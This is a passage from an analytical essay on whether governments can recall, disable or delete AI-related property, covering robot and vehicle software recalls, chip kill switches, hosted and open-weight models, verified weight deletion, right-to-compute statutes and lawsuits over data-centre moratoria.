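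Owners can resist remote changes, but they usually give something up. A robot that never goes online cannot receive an update, but it loses whatever functions need the maker's servers. A skilled owner may find a flaw that lets them install different software. A government that wants a device changed also needs the maker's cooperation, and the maker may be bankrupt or foreign. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and found that the maker could reach its battery and power controls over the mobile network. Yutong could in theory have stopped the bus, but Norway could not easily have forced the company to do so.

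If Congress ordered 1X to send its NEO robots an update that permanently disabled them, buyers would keep the hardware but lose nearly everything that made it worth $20,000. They could argue that the order had the same effect as a seizure, and the government could answer, as in Maryland's bump-stock case, that it had acquired nothing. I know of no American court that has decided such a case. The dispute would mostly be about money. Unless a court suspended the order first, the robots would already have stopped, so the buyers, unlike Canada's gun owners, could not keep a working product while hoping for a reversal.

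A robot company that disabled its customers' property could expect lawsuits, so it would probably insist on a clear legal order before it acted. Apple, for example, agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle claims that its updates had slowed down older iPhones, though it denied wrongdoing.

### What American vehicle recalls achieve

Car recalls are a good test of remote control because the same regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees both physical repairs and software updates. Manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, but under the U.S. Code the Secretary of Transportation can order a manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it, after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect. The manufacturer may repair the car, replace it or refund its price minus depreciation.

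The manufacturer must fix the car when someone presents it for repair. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, confirms that federal law does not require individual owners to get recalled vehicles repaired. But the U.S. Code generally forbids dealers to deliver a recalled new car, and rental companies to rent out a recalled car, until the defect is fixed.

Many private owners never bring their recalled cars in for repair. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the major manufacturers had fixed 62.1 per cent of the light vehicles they recalled between 2018 and 2022, counting repairs up to the fifth quarterly report on each recall. The rate was 84 per cent for recalls in which the oldest car was at most three years old, and 34 per cent for those in which it was ten or more. It was also higher when repairs were available sooner, at about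 67 per cent if they were available within 60 days and about 45 per cent if they took over a year.

Some owners do not have a recalled car repaired even when the defect can kill. Air bags made by Takata had killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400 by the time of GAO's report. Car manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly, offered loan cars and sent mechanics to people's homes, which raised the completion rate to almost 80 per cent.

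Recalls seem to work better when there is a register of owners. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate for vehicles recalled in 2021 was 61.5 per cent, but the rates for child seats, tyres and other equipment were all below 20 per cent. The agency's main explanation is that states register vehicles, so manufacturers can find the owners. New Zealand's experience with registered guns is consistent with this. People may also care more about a faulty car than a faulty tyre. States don't register household robots, so a recall by letter might do as badly as one for child seats.

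Remote updates avoid much of this difficulty. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers used them as all or part of the remedy in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles, roughly one in seven of those recalled. In May 2026 Tesla recalled 218,868 cars because the rear-camera image could appear late. Fox Business' *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue* reports the company's claim that over 99.92 per cent had already installed the new software, which would leave about 175 cars. At the average completion rate for physical repairs, about 83,000 would have remained unfixed.

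Tesla's figure is self-reported and concerns a small change that nobody had reason to refuse. Owners may behave differently when an update takes away something they like. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy four months later. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Whether a remote update reaches every device therefore depends partly on how much choice the maker gives owners.

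In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA is examining whether a system that relies on cameras can work in glare, dust and other poor visibility, and had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. If the cameras are inadequate, Tesla might only be able to remotely switch off functions that many customers paid thousands of dollars for.

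### Robotaxis and updates that did not work

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can update its cars even more easily than Tesla can because it owns them. After a robotaxi drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo gave all 3,791 affected vehicles an interim update the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that Waymo could do this without notifying any owners. But the full remedy was still in development when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported on the recall in May.

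The company's other recalls show that an update can reach every car and still fail to correct the fault.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 | NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed |
| April–May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim update on the day of the incident; full remedy took longer |
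| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Freeway rides resumed in July; similar incidents in November |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Not reported | Remedy still in development when Waymo announced the recall |
| November 2026 | Misreading police who direct traffic | Not reported | Waymo had completed the update two weeks earlier |

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest example of a software fix that failed. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo claimed to have corrected the software. The cars stayed on the road during the recall. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the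 violations happened after the update.

California responded to the construction-zone fault by restricting where Waymo's cars could drive. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May and restarted them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After its cars entered another construction zone, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other American markets.

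A single order from California was enough because Waymo needs the state's permission to run driverless cars and controls the whole fleet. The state did not have to take any cars or wait for a software fix. A state that wanted the same control over household robots could license the company that operates them. Such an order would be easier to enforce if the company rented the robots out than if it had sold them to people who might disconnect them.

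### Objections to remote control

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had uploaded these editions did not hold the American rights. Amazon refunded the buyers, but its licence had given them the right to keep a "permanent copy". Justin Gawronski, a high-school student, sued because the deletion had made his notes on *1984* useless. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the company's handling of the problem stupid.

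In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books remotely from Kindles in use in the United States, with a few exceptions. It could still delete a book if the customer agreed, asked for a refund or failed to pay, if the file threatened the device or network, or if a court or regulator ordered it. The promise therefore limited what Amazon could do on its own initiative, but not what the state could order it to do. Contracts for AI devices could include the same exception, and a company's promise not to interfere would then leave a public authority's powers intact.

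Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out this position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* on 5 August 2025. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and some members of the US Congress wanted chips to report their location.

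His main argument was that a switch built permanently into a chip would create a single weak point, which hackers or hostile states could exploit to disable hospitals, financial systems and other services that depend on the chips. He cited the serious flaws researchers found in the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. He accepted phone features that find or erase a lost device, because the user chooses to turn them on. He compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

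The comparison helps his critics more than he intended, because many carmakers can already change how a car drives after selling it, and regulators rely on this to correct dangerous faults. Software updates also carry a similar security risk, since a thief who stole a maker's signing key could attack many devices at once. Reber's argument about permanence is better. A company can usually correct a flaw in software but may have to replace a flawed chip. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, as foreign customers may avoid chips that another government could turn off.

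Others think the control would be worth the risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to prove their location before they can function, which would act as a conditional off switch. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. He agrees with Reber that security is hard, and writes that monitoring devices for chips would have to progress beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Bostrom's idea of dividing the keys among several countries would make abuse by one government harder but would not remove flaws in the hardware.

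If Reber is right about Nvidia's existing products, a new rule would come too late for them. The government would have to find those chips and go to them in person, or cut off their electricity. Otherwise, owners would keep practical control of the chips for as long as they worked.

### Hosted models and the protests over GPT-4o

A provider can replace a hosted model without updating anything on the user's side, because the user has only an account. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users liked for its warm manner, with GPT-5. It gave users no warning, and many complained that they had lost a companion or a tool they worked with. OpenAI began restoring GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

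On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Thousands of people signed petitions against the removal, but OpenAI went ahead as scheduled. Users had no copy of the model to keep using, and a ChatGPT subscription did not entitle them to a particular model.

The protests had some effect the first time, when OpenAI had an easy way to satisfy its customers. By the second time, nearly everyone used the replacement. This suggests that users' attachment to a hosted model can delay its withdrawal through commercial pressure, even though they have no property right in it. A government might face similar pressure from voters. But people who lost GPT-4o could still use other models in ChatGPT, whereas a ban on all chatbots would take away much more from many more people.

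Governments can use the same central control. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority announced an order against OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day and offered refunds to subscribers there. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. During the block, some Italians reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks that hid their location. A single country can therefore restrict a hosted model within a day, but it needs other states' cooperation to stop the model everywhere.

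Withdrawal also leaves the model intact. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August 2025 because it still had the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A government that only wanted to stop the public from using a model could let the company keep the weights. If it feared that someone might steal them or use them in secret, it would need the company to delete them.

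### Models that companies had to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required several companies to delete models as a remedy for misusing data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading users about the technology and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had collected without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

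The FTC applied the same idea to other businesses. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received either to do the same.

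The FTC checked deletion mainly through the companies' own statements. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and then had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The agency could ask for records later and seek fines if the company broke the order. These rules give employees a strong reason to tell the truth, especially if a colleague might report them, but the FTC cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy on a private drive.

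These orders show that an American agency can get model weights deleted without paying for them. But the FTC had accused the companies of obtaining or using data illegally, and they agreed to settle, so no court had to decide whether deletion took their property. A developer that trained its model lawfully could argue that its weights are a trade secret and demand compensation, as earlier cases on secret data suggest. It would also lose more than Everalbum, which by then called itself Paravision and said it had already released a new model that used none of the Ever photos.

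### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no single company controls them. The leading open models occupy about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so one fits on a common two-terabyte drive. Downloading it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Whoever has a copy needs no further contact with the developer, who therefore cannot withdraw it or disable it with an update.

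According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government could therefore watch every large data centre and still miss someone running a copy on a single server. People can also make a copy cheaper or slower by compressing the weights or running them on ordinary computers.

If *n* people hold separate copies, and the authorities find and delete each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of deleting them all is *pⁿ*.

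| Number of copies | Authorities delete 99% of copies on average | Authorities delete 99.9% of copies on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% chance that none survives | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Recovering 99 per cent of guns or robots would be a great success, but if a single copy of a model survives, its owner can make thousands more. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they leave out any new copies made during the search.

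In May 2013, the US State Department told the group Defense Distributed to take down its design files for a 3D-printed pistol. The group complied within days of publishing them, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained available on other websites. The government had a legal basis for its demand and a publisher willing to obey, but neither gave it a way to remove those copies.

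A ban on an open model would still have some effect. Hospitals and large firms would stop using it to avoid prosecution, cloud companies would refuse to run it, and popular websites would remove the file. Casual users might not bother looking for it elsewhere. Barnett thinks authorities might also be able to stop a model from spreading further if its developer had shared it with only a small group. These measures could work well against harms from mass use, such as some people's dependence on companion chatbots, but would work badly against a model that could help one determined person build a weapon.

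Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that largely avoids this problem. They work at the same institute as Barnett and also fear that more powerful AI could cause human extinction. But they consider current AI safe enough to keep, so their draft would ban large new training runs while letting people continue to use existing models. The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of today's largest open models, so people could keep running such models unmonitored.

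That concession is acceptable only if current models are safe. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, argues that if developers released a catastrophically dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored group of chips, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, so owners who use ordinary hardware for harmless work would face heavier restrictions because of a model someone else released.

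### Proving that a model is gone

Deletion is uncertain even if a company has never published its model. Frontier developers train a model on many chips at once, with copies of the weights on different machines. They also save *checkpoints*, versions of the weights stored at intervals so that training can resume after a failure. To delete the model, a company would have to find all of these, as well as any backups and any copies that employees had made for tests.

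A company could probably satisfy itself that it had deleted a model's weights. Proving it to a suspicious foreign government is much harder, and Barnett calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof logs of the training process would help, but they might miss an attack that reads the weights indirectly, for example by measuring signals the hardware gives off. The developer has the best opportunity for such an attack because the machines are in its own building. Someone may also have stolen the weights before the inspectors arrived.

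Computer scientists can prove that a particular device has been erased. In a *proof of secure erasure*, which Perito and Tsudik described in 2010, an inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then checks that the device has stored it all, which leaves no room for the old contents. The inspector has to know the true size of the memory and make sure that the device cannot get help from another machine during the test. A treaty organisation could use something like this on a drive that a company handed over, but it would learn nothing about drives the company had kept.

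Barnett therefore recommends that states prevent the training of dangerous models. If one already exists, he recommends that the authorities at least monitor its developer's chips and keep watching for leaks. The FTC could accept a sworn statement from Everalbum because a hidden copy of its facial-recognition model would have posed only a modest danger. Two rival states that had agreed to delete their most powerful military models would have much more to fear from a false statement.

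### When the obstacle is legal and when it is physical

The obstacles to stopping connected devices and hosted models are mainly legal and political. Someone already has the technical means to stop them, so a government needs the authority to order that person or company to act, and perhaps the money to compensate owners. Chips without a remote switch also have to be physically reached, but this problem is limited because officials can visit a data centre and its owner cannot copy the hardware. Open weights are harder to remove because people can copy them, so a government could win every lawsuit and still leave copies in use.

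Open weights are easiest to control by law before they are published, when one developer has the file and a court can reach that developer. But in the United States the developer could object that a ban on publication violates freedom of speech, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. No court has directly decided whether that protection covers model weights, which no person wrote and few people could learn anything from by reading. A lawsuit over that question could delay a ban for years. If a court let the developer publish in the meantime, the government could not recall the published copies even if it later won.

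## Right-to-compute laws and lawsuits over data-centre bans

American owners of AI hardware usually can't stop a government from restricting its use, but some are trying to gain that power. Montana passed a law in 2025 that lets courts strike down limits on owning and using computers, and legislators in other states have proposed similar laws. Property developers are also suing counties and towns that have stopped them from building data centres.

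### The Montana Right to Compute Act

In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's clauses on freedom of expression and on acquiring, possessing and protecting property also contain a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including "computational resources". The act defines that term broadly enough to cover a household robot, a file of model weights and a data centre.

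Under the act's main rule, a restriction on owning or lawfully using these things must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A *narrowly tailored* rule restricts no more than its purpose requires. A *compelling* interest is one of the highest order in protecting the public, and one that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

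- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with people who deceive or defraud the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances from data-centre buildings and equipment

The list is open, so a court could accept other purposes.

The act leaves some doubt about what an owner has to prove. Its main clause describes restrictions that infringe "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this as requiring the owner of a banned robot to show that the ban affected speech as well as property. The act's opening findings support a broader reading, because they apply the test to any restriction on lawful private use. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because the legislature decides what is lawful. If Montana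 made it a crime to train a model above a certain size, the state could argue that the act no longer protected such training.

The act also imposes one duty on users of AI. An organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, must write a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the system. The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, but a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty covers only systems that make or substantially contribute to "consequential" decisions, a term the act doesn't define.

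An earlier version of the Montana bill required a way to shut these systems down, but legislators replaced that requirement with the policy. A power company can therefore comply with the law without installing an off switch. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan that supports such laws, wrongly reports that the Montana law requires a shutdown mechanism.

### Striking down a rule instead of paying for it

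American courts normally defer to lawmakers on economic rules. Under *rational-basis review*, a judge upholds a rule if lawmakers could reasonably have believed that it would serve a legitimate purpose. The challenger has to prove otherwise and seldom can. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must prove that it has a compelling purpose and no less restrictive way to achieve it. Courts mostly reserve this test for rules that classify people by race, restrict speech because of its content or burden some other fundamental right. Montana's act applies nearly the same test to government restrictions on computers.

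Suppose a Montana city bans training runs above a certain size because it fears that powerful models could help people make weapons. An AI company could challenge the ban on several grounds.

| Ground | What the court would ask | Result if the company wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Could lawmakers reasonably have expected the ban to reduce the danger? | The ban is void |
| Takings Clause | Does the ban burden the company's property so heavily that the public should pay? | The city owes compensation but may keep the ban |
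| Right-to-compute test | Has the city proved that the ban is necessary and that nothing milder would work? | The ban is void, even if the city offers to pay |

The right-to-compute test is dangerous for the city because the city bears a heavy burden of proof and, if it loses, cannot keep its restriction by paying compensation. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the test moves the owner's protection from a liability rule towards a property rule.

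The city could still win. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling purpose, but the city would also have to show that its ban was necessary to prevent them. The company could call experts who doubt the danger, or propose a milder rule, such as safety tests before a model's release. Necessity is hard to prove for a harm that has never happened. A noise limit on a data centre's generators would be much easier to defend, because nuisance is on the act's list and the neighbours can measure the noise.

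### What an ordinary statute can bind

Montana's act defines "government entity" to include the state itself, but one legislature cannot stop a later one from changing an ordinary statute. Montana's legislators could repeal the act, or ban a type of AI system and exempt the ban from the act's test. Even without an exemption, the ban might prevail, because courts often favor a later, more specific law over an earlier, general one.

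A constitutional right to compute would be harder to remove than a statutory one. Montana's act claims to describe what the state constitution already protects, but courts decide what the constitution means. If the state's Supreme Court agreed with the legislature, the right would survive a repeal of the act. Otherwise owners have only the statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) places the statute in a chapter of the state code about agency actions that affect private property.

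The act limits cities, counties and state agencies because they cannot repeal it, but it doesn't limit Congress. The act states that it does not pre-empt federal law, and no state statute could, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. A national limit on AI chips, or a law carrying out an international agreement on them, would apply in Montana as in any other state.

Montana's act could still slow a national decision indirectly. Governments often copy rules that a city or an agency has tried first, and the act makes such trials harder in Montana. Repealing it also takes a vote in both chambers, which gives owners another chance to lobby.

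### New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina

The *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. It uses nearly the same words as the Montana act but leaves out the duty to write a risk management policy.

New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill passed the state House in March 2026. The Senate voted in May, and the bill ended up in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026). The Mackinac Center reports that other New Hampshire legislators wanted to put the right into the state constitution, where a later legislature could not have repealed it by an ordinary vote. South Carolina's bill was introduced in January 2026 and went to committee. It isn't known to have become law, and the two-year legislative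 session has since ended.

The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* came out of a House committee in June 2026. The full House is not known to have voted on it, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the end of December. The bill would bar cities, counties and state agencies from restricting the lawful use, development, deployment or possession of a computational resource unless the restriction passes a test like Montana's. It covers existing rules as well as new ones. Its definition of "state agency" excludes the General Assembly, so it would not even nominally limit the state's legislature.

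Supporters say people already have a right to use computers, so the government should have to justify any limit. The Mackinac Center thinks this would attract AI companies, because they could invest without fearing sudden restrictions. It quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who argues that the Ohio bill is not "hands-off", since fraud, deception and harassment would stay illegal. Nearly everyone who spoke at the bill's four early hearings favoured it, and the opponents mostly talked about data centres' water use.

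A critic can answer that a right should restrain the body that grants it, as freedom of speech does when it protects people whom legislators dislike. A right-to-compute statute protects an owner only until the legislature decides otherwise. Its listed exceptions are also mostly rules that voters already want, such as those against fraud and deepfakes. On this view, the statutes help individual owners less than they help the state government, which gains power over its cities and agencies.

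The critic is right about what these laws do, but a supporter could welcome it, since a company that runs data centres in twenty counties may prefer a single set of state rules. It is harder to defend making the government prove that a restriction is necessary. That requirement suits ordinary uses of a computer, where a mistaken ban does a lot of harm and a delay in banning does little. But if a system might cause a disaster, a government that waits for proof may act too late.

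### Vested rights in an unfinished data centre

If the bill passed, it could put many Ohio towns' restrictions on data centres at risk. By September 2026, Ohio had more than 100 active *moratoria* on data centres, temporary bans that give officials time to write permanent rules. In November, 18 Ohio communities voted on whether to curb or ban data centres, and all 18 voted yes, according to Henry (2026), in *Lame duck data center legislation?*. Under the bill, each town would have to prove that nothing milder than its ban would work, unless a court decided that the law didn't cover limits on construction.

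Most of these moratoria are about water, electricity, noise and pollution, but a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 is aimed at AI itself. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers (WilmerHale, *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*). Congress has not passed the bill.

A landowner generally has no right to keep the zoning rules that applied when they bought the land. The main exception is a *vested right*, which lets a developer finish a project under the old rules. Many states require the developer to have a valid permit and to have spent substantially in good-faith reliance on it, while others require only a complete permit application.

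If a county adopts a moratorium on data centres, a company that has only bought land will usually have to wait. One that has a permit and has poured the foundations can usually finish building. If a company has applied for a permit but not yet received it, whether it can go ahead depends on the state.

A vested right is stronger than a claim for compensation, because it exempts the project from the ban. It is also narrower, since it protects one project at one site. It works like the exemptions for existing owners that Shavell analysed, extended to unfinished projects.

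### The Hill County lawsuit

In 2025 a company called RCM Hill began planning a 1,235-megawatt data centre in Hill County, a rural county in Texas. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) says the company spent nearly $1 million over 16 months on studies, deposits and contracts to buy more than 800 acres. It says the company agreed to pay over $80 million for the land, about $100,000 an acre, although the county appraised most of it at $7,100 an acre. It also says that Shane Brassell, the county's elected chief executive, confirmed in a letter to the company that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

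On 12 May 2026 the county's governing body voted three to two for a moratorium of up to a year. According to the complaint, Brassell called the measure illegal at the meeting and then voted for it. The county's attorney told the members he did not believe they had the authority to pass it.

RCM Hill sued in federal court on 27 May and claimed that the county's liability exceeded $100 million. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) sorts the claims into a few groups:

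- The county had no legal power to impose a moratorium.
- The moratorium took the company's property without payment, either because it destroyed all economic use or under the *Penn Central* factors.
- The county had acted arbitrarily and without a fair procedure.
- The moratorium unlawfully impaired existing contracts and applied new rules retroactively.

The argument about the county's legal authority was strong, because a Texas county has no general police power and can do only what the state constitution or a statute allows. In 2023 the state's attorney general had concluded that another county could not impose a moratorium on solar power.

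The demand for $100 million looks much weaker. The sum was more than a hundred times what the company had spent, so it must have rested mostly on the expected value of an unbuilt project. The moratorium was also temporary, and *Tahoe-Sierra* makes it hard to treat a temporary halt as a total loss. The four landowners, who were not suing, arguably had more at stake than the developer. If the sales had fallen through and the land was worth only its appraised value, they would have missed out on about $74 million.

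On 4 June the county's governing body unanimously repealed the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2026) puts this eight days after the company sued and two weeks after the county adopted the moratorium, but the adoption and repeal dates are 23 days apart. The county replaced the ban with a checklist that makes developers disclose a project's effects on roads, infrastructure and resources. Brassell still considered the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground. WilmerHale reports that the company later dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

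RCM Hill had a good reason to accept so little. The Texas grid operator was allocating electricity to large projects in a one-time process, and the company had to declare by 10 July that it held every discretionary approval it needed, or that it needed none. It could not declare this while the moratorium lasted, and missing the deadline would have delayed the project by a year or more. The repeal was probably worth far more to the company than a long fight over damages.

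No court ruled on whether Hill County had taken any property, although the case is often cited as proof that a property owner can defeat a ban on data centres. The county gave way on a measure that its attorney thought it had no power to adopt. A city with zoning powers, or a state legislature, would not have faced that doubt about its authority.

### What other courts have decided

Lawsuits elsewhere have gone both ways.

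| Place | Measure | Developer's position | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County, North Carolina | 12-month moratorium | Zoning permit; over $11 million spent | Judge exempted the developer, September 2026 |
| Imperial County, California | Emergency moratorium | Earlier county approval | Court found too little evidence of an emergency, but a judge also overturned the approval, September 2026 |
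| Nashville, Tennessee | Temporary halt to certain permits | About $23 million spent on land | Federal judge dismissed all nine claims; the company could refile three |
| Springfield, Missouri | Moratorium, probably until February 2027 | Planned project | Judge refused to suspend the moratorium, November 2026 |
| Benton County, Missouri | Moratorium | Suit by affiliates of the Springfield developer | Developers won an injunction, October 2026 |
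| Monroe Township, New Jersey | Permanent ban | Land bought for $5 million; disputed application | In federal court; no ruling reported |
| Phoenix, Arizona | Special permit for data centres | Land bought in 2021 and millions spent on preparing it | One claim dismissed; another pending at last report |

Chatham County is the clearest success for vested rights. The site had been zoned for heavy industry since 2018. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* reports that in October 2025 the county issued a zoning permit confirming that a data centre was allowed there once public water and sewers were available, and that the company says they were. The county adopted its moratorium the following February. The county's web page, *Data Center Moratorium*, says officials wanted time to study water use, energy demand, noise and pollution before any project went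 ahead.

In its complaint, the developer Eco TIP (2026) argued that its permit and spending gave it vested rights. It also relied on North Carolina's *permit choice* statute, which lets an applicant keep the rules that applied when it filed. A judge exempted the company from the one-year ban (Beck 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). The company won because its project was so far along before the ban, so the same reasoning would not help a developer who arrived later.

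Opponents of a data centre in Imperial County also went to court. On 9 September a judge overturned the county's approval of the project because officials had not studied its environmental effects, according to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). The developer defeated the county's moratorium two weeks later. California law allows an emergency moratorium only against a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports a ruling that the county had not shown one. The developer would still have to go through the environmental review.

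A Nashville case shows that heavy spending is not enough to sustain such a lawsuit. A federal judge dismissed DC BLOX's suit although the developer had paid about $23 million for land near the city's zoo, more than twenty times what RCM Hill had spent in Texas. The judge could not tell which property interest the company thought it had lost, and he left questions of Tennessee law to the state courts. NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* quotes his remark that the company may feel it got a "raw deal", which does not by itself make a federal case. *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* (Monterose, 2026), a report of the ruling from 7 October, describes the company's account of its property interest as inconsistent.

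A lawsuit can also fail because it comes too early. A city in Michigan has asked a federal judge to dismiss a challenge to its one-year moratorium, arguing that a pause is not a final decision about anyone's land (Goldberg, *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*, 2026). If judges accept that argument, many moratoria will expire before a court considers whether they took property. KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports that the developer in Springfield was denied an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm.

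Monroe Township's ban will be a harder test because it is permanent. In early 2025 the township changed its plans to allow data centres on land that Hexa Builders owned, but in April 2026 it banned them everywhere. Hexa is suing for $300 million, sixty times what it paid for the site in 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* lists some of the suit's 20 counts, including claims that the township treats data centres and warehouses unequally and that data centres are a "medium of expression" protected by the First Amendment. If courts accepted the speech claim, they could review many limits on data centres much more strictly, even without a right-to-compute law. Stricter review seems unlikely for a ban that concerns noise and water and applies whatever the computers are used for.

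Hexa may have a stronger argument based on when it filed its application. New Jersey reviews a development application under the rules in force when it was filed, provided that the application is complete. Hexa claims to have filed two weeks before the ban, but the township found the application incomplete.

Phoenix faces a claim under a different kind of statute, Arizona's Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006. It requires governments to compensate owners if a new land-use law lowers the value of their land, so owners can claim for far smaller losses than the Takings Clause normally requires. A developer is asking for more than $54 million because the city's 2025 rules would force it to buy better cooling and soundproofing, according to KJZZ's *Court* (2026). Proposition 207 exempts rules that protect public health, and the judge had set a hearing for 17 November on whether the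 city's rules qualify.

Arizona's Proposition 207 makes a government pay for a restriction, whereas Montana's act can void it. Arizona's law is harder to remove, though, because the state constitution forbids legislators to repeal voter-approved measures. For a city with a small budget, having to pay may be little different from having the restriction voided. If Phoenix had to pay $54 million for each planned data centre, it would probably give up its rules.

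Developers have done best when officials lacked the power to act, skipped a required step or had already approved the project. None of their reported victories is known to rest on the Takings Clause.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Fear of a lawsuit can deter officials from restricting data centres, even if the developer would not win. The best evidence comes from Forsyth County, North Carolina, where a commissioner proposed a six-month moratorium in the autumn of 2026. The county's attorney, citing the ruling against Chatham County, warned that a lawsuit was a real possibility and advised the board to set money aside for one. The commissioner replied that his moratorium would not repeat Chatham's mistake because it would apply only to new proposals. The board voted it down five to two, according to WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*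 (2026).

His reply was sound, because a company that has not yet proposed anything will rarely have a vested right. The fear of a lawsuit therefore seems to have stopped even a measure drafted to avoid the strongest claim, though some members may have disliked the moratorium anyway and used the legal risk as an excuse. Nearby, Sanford and Lee County also decided against a moratorium, which they called a "legal quagmire", and tightened their rules for data centres instead.

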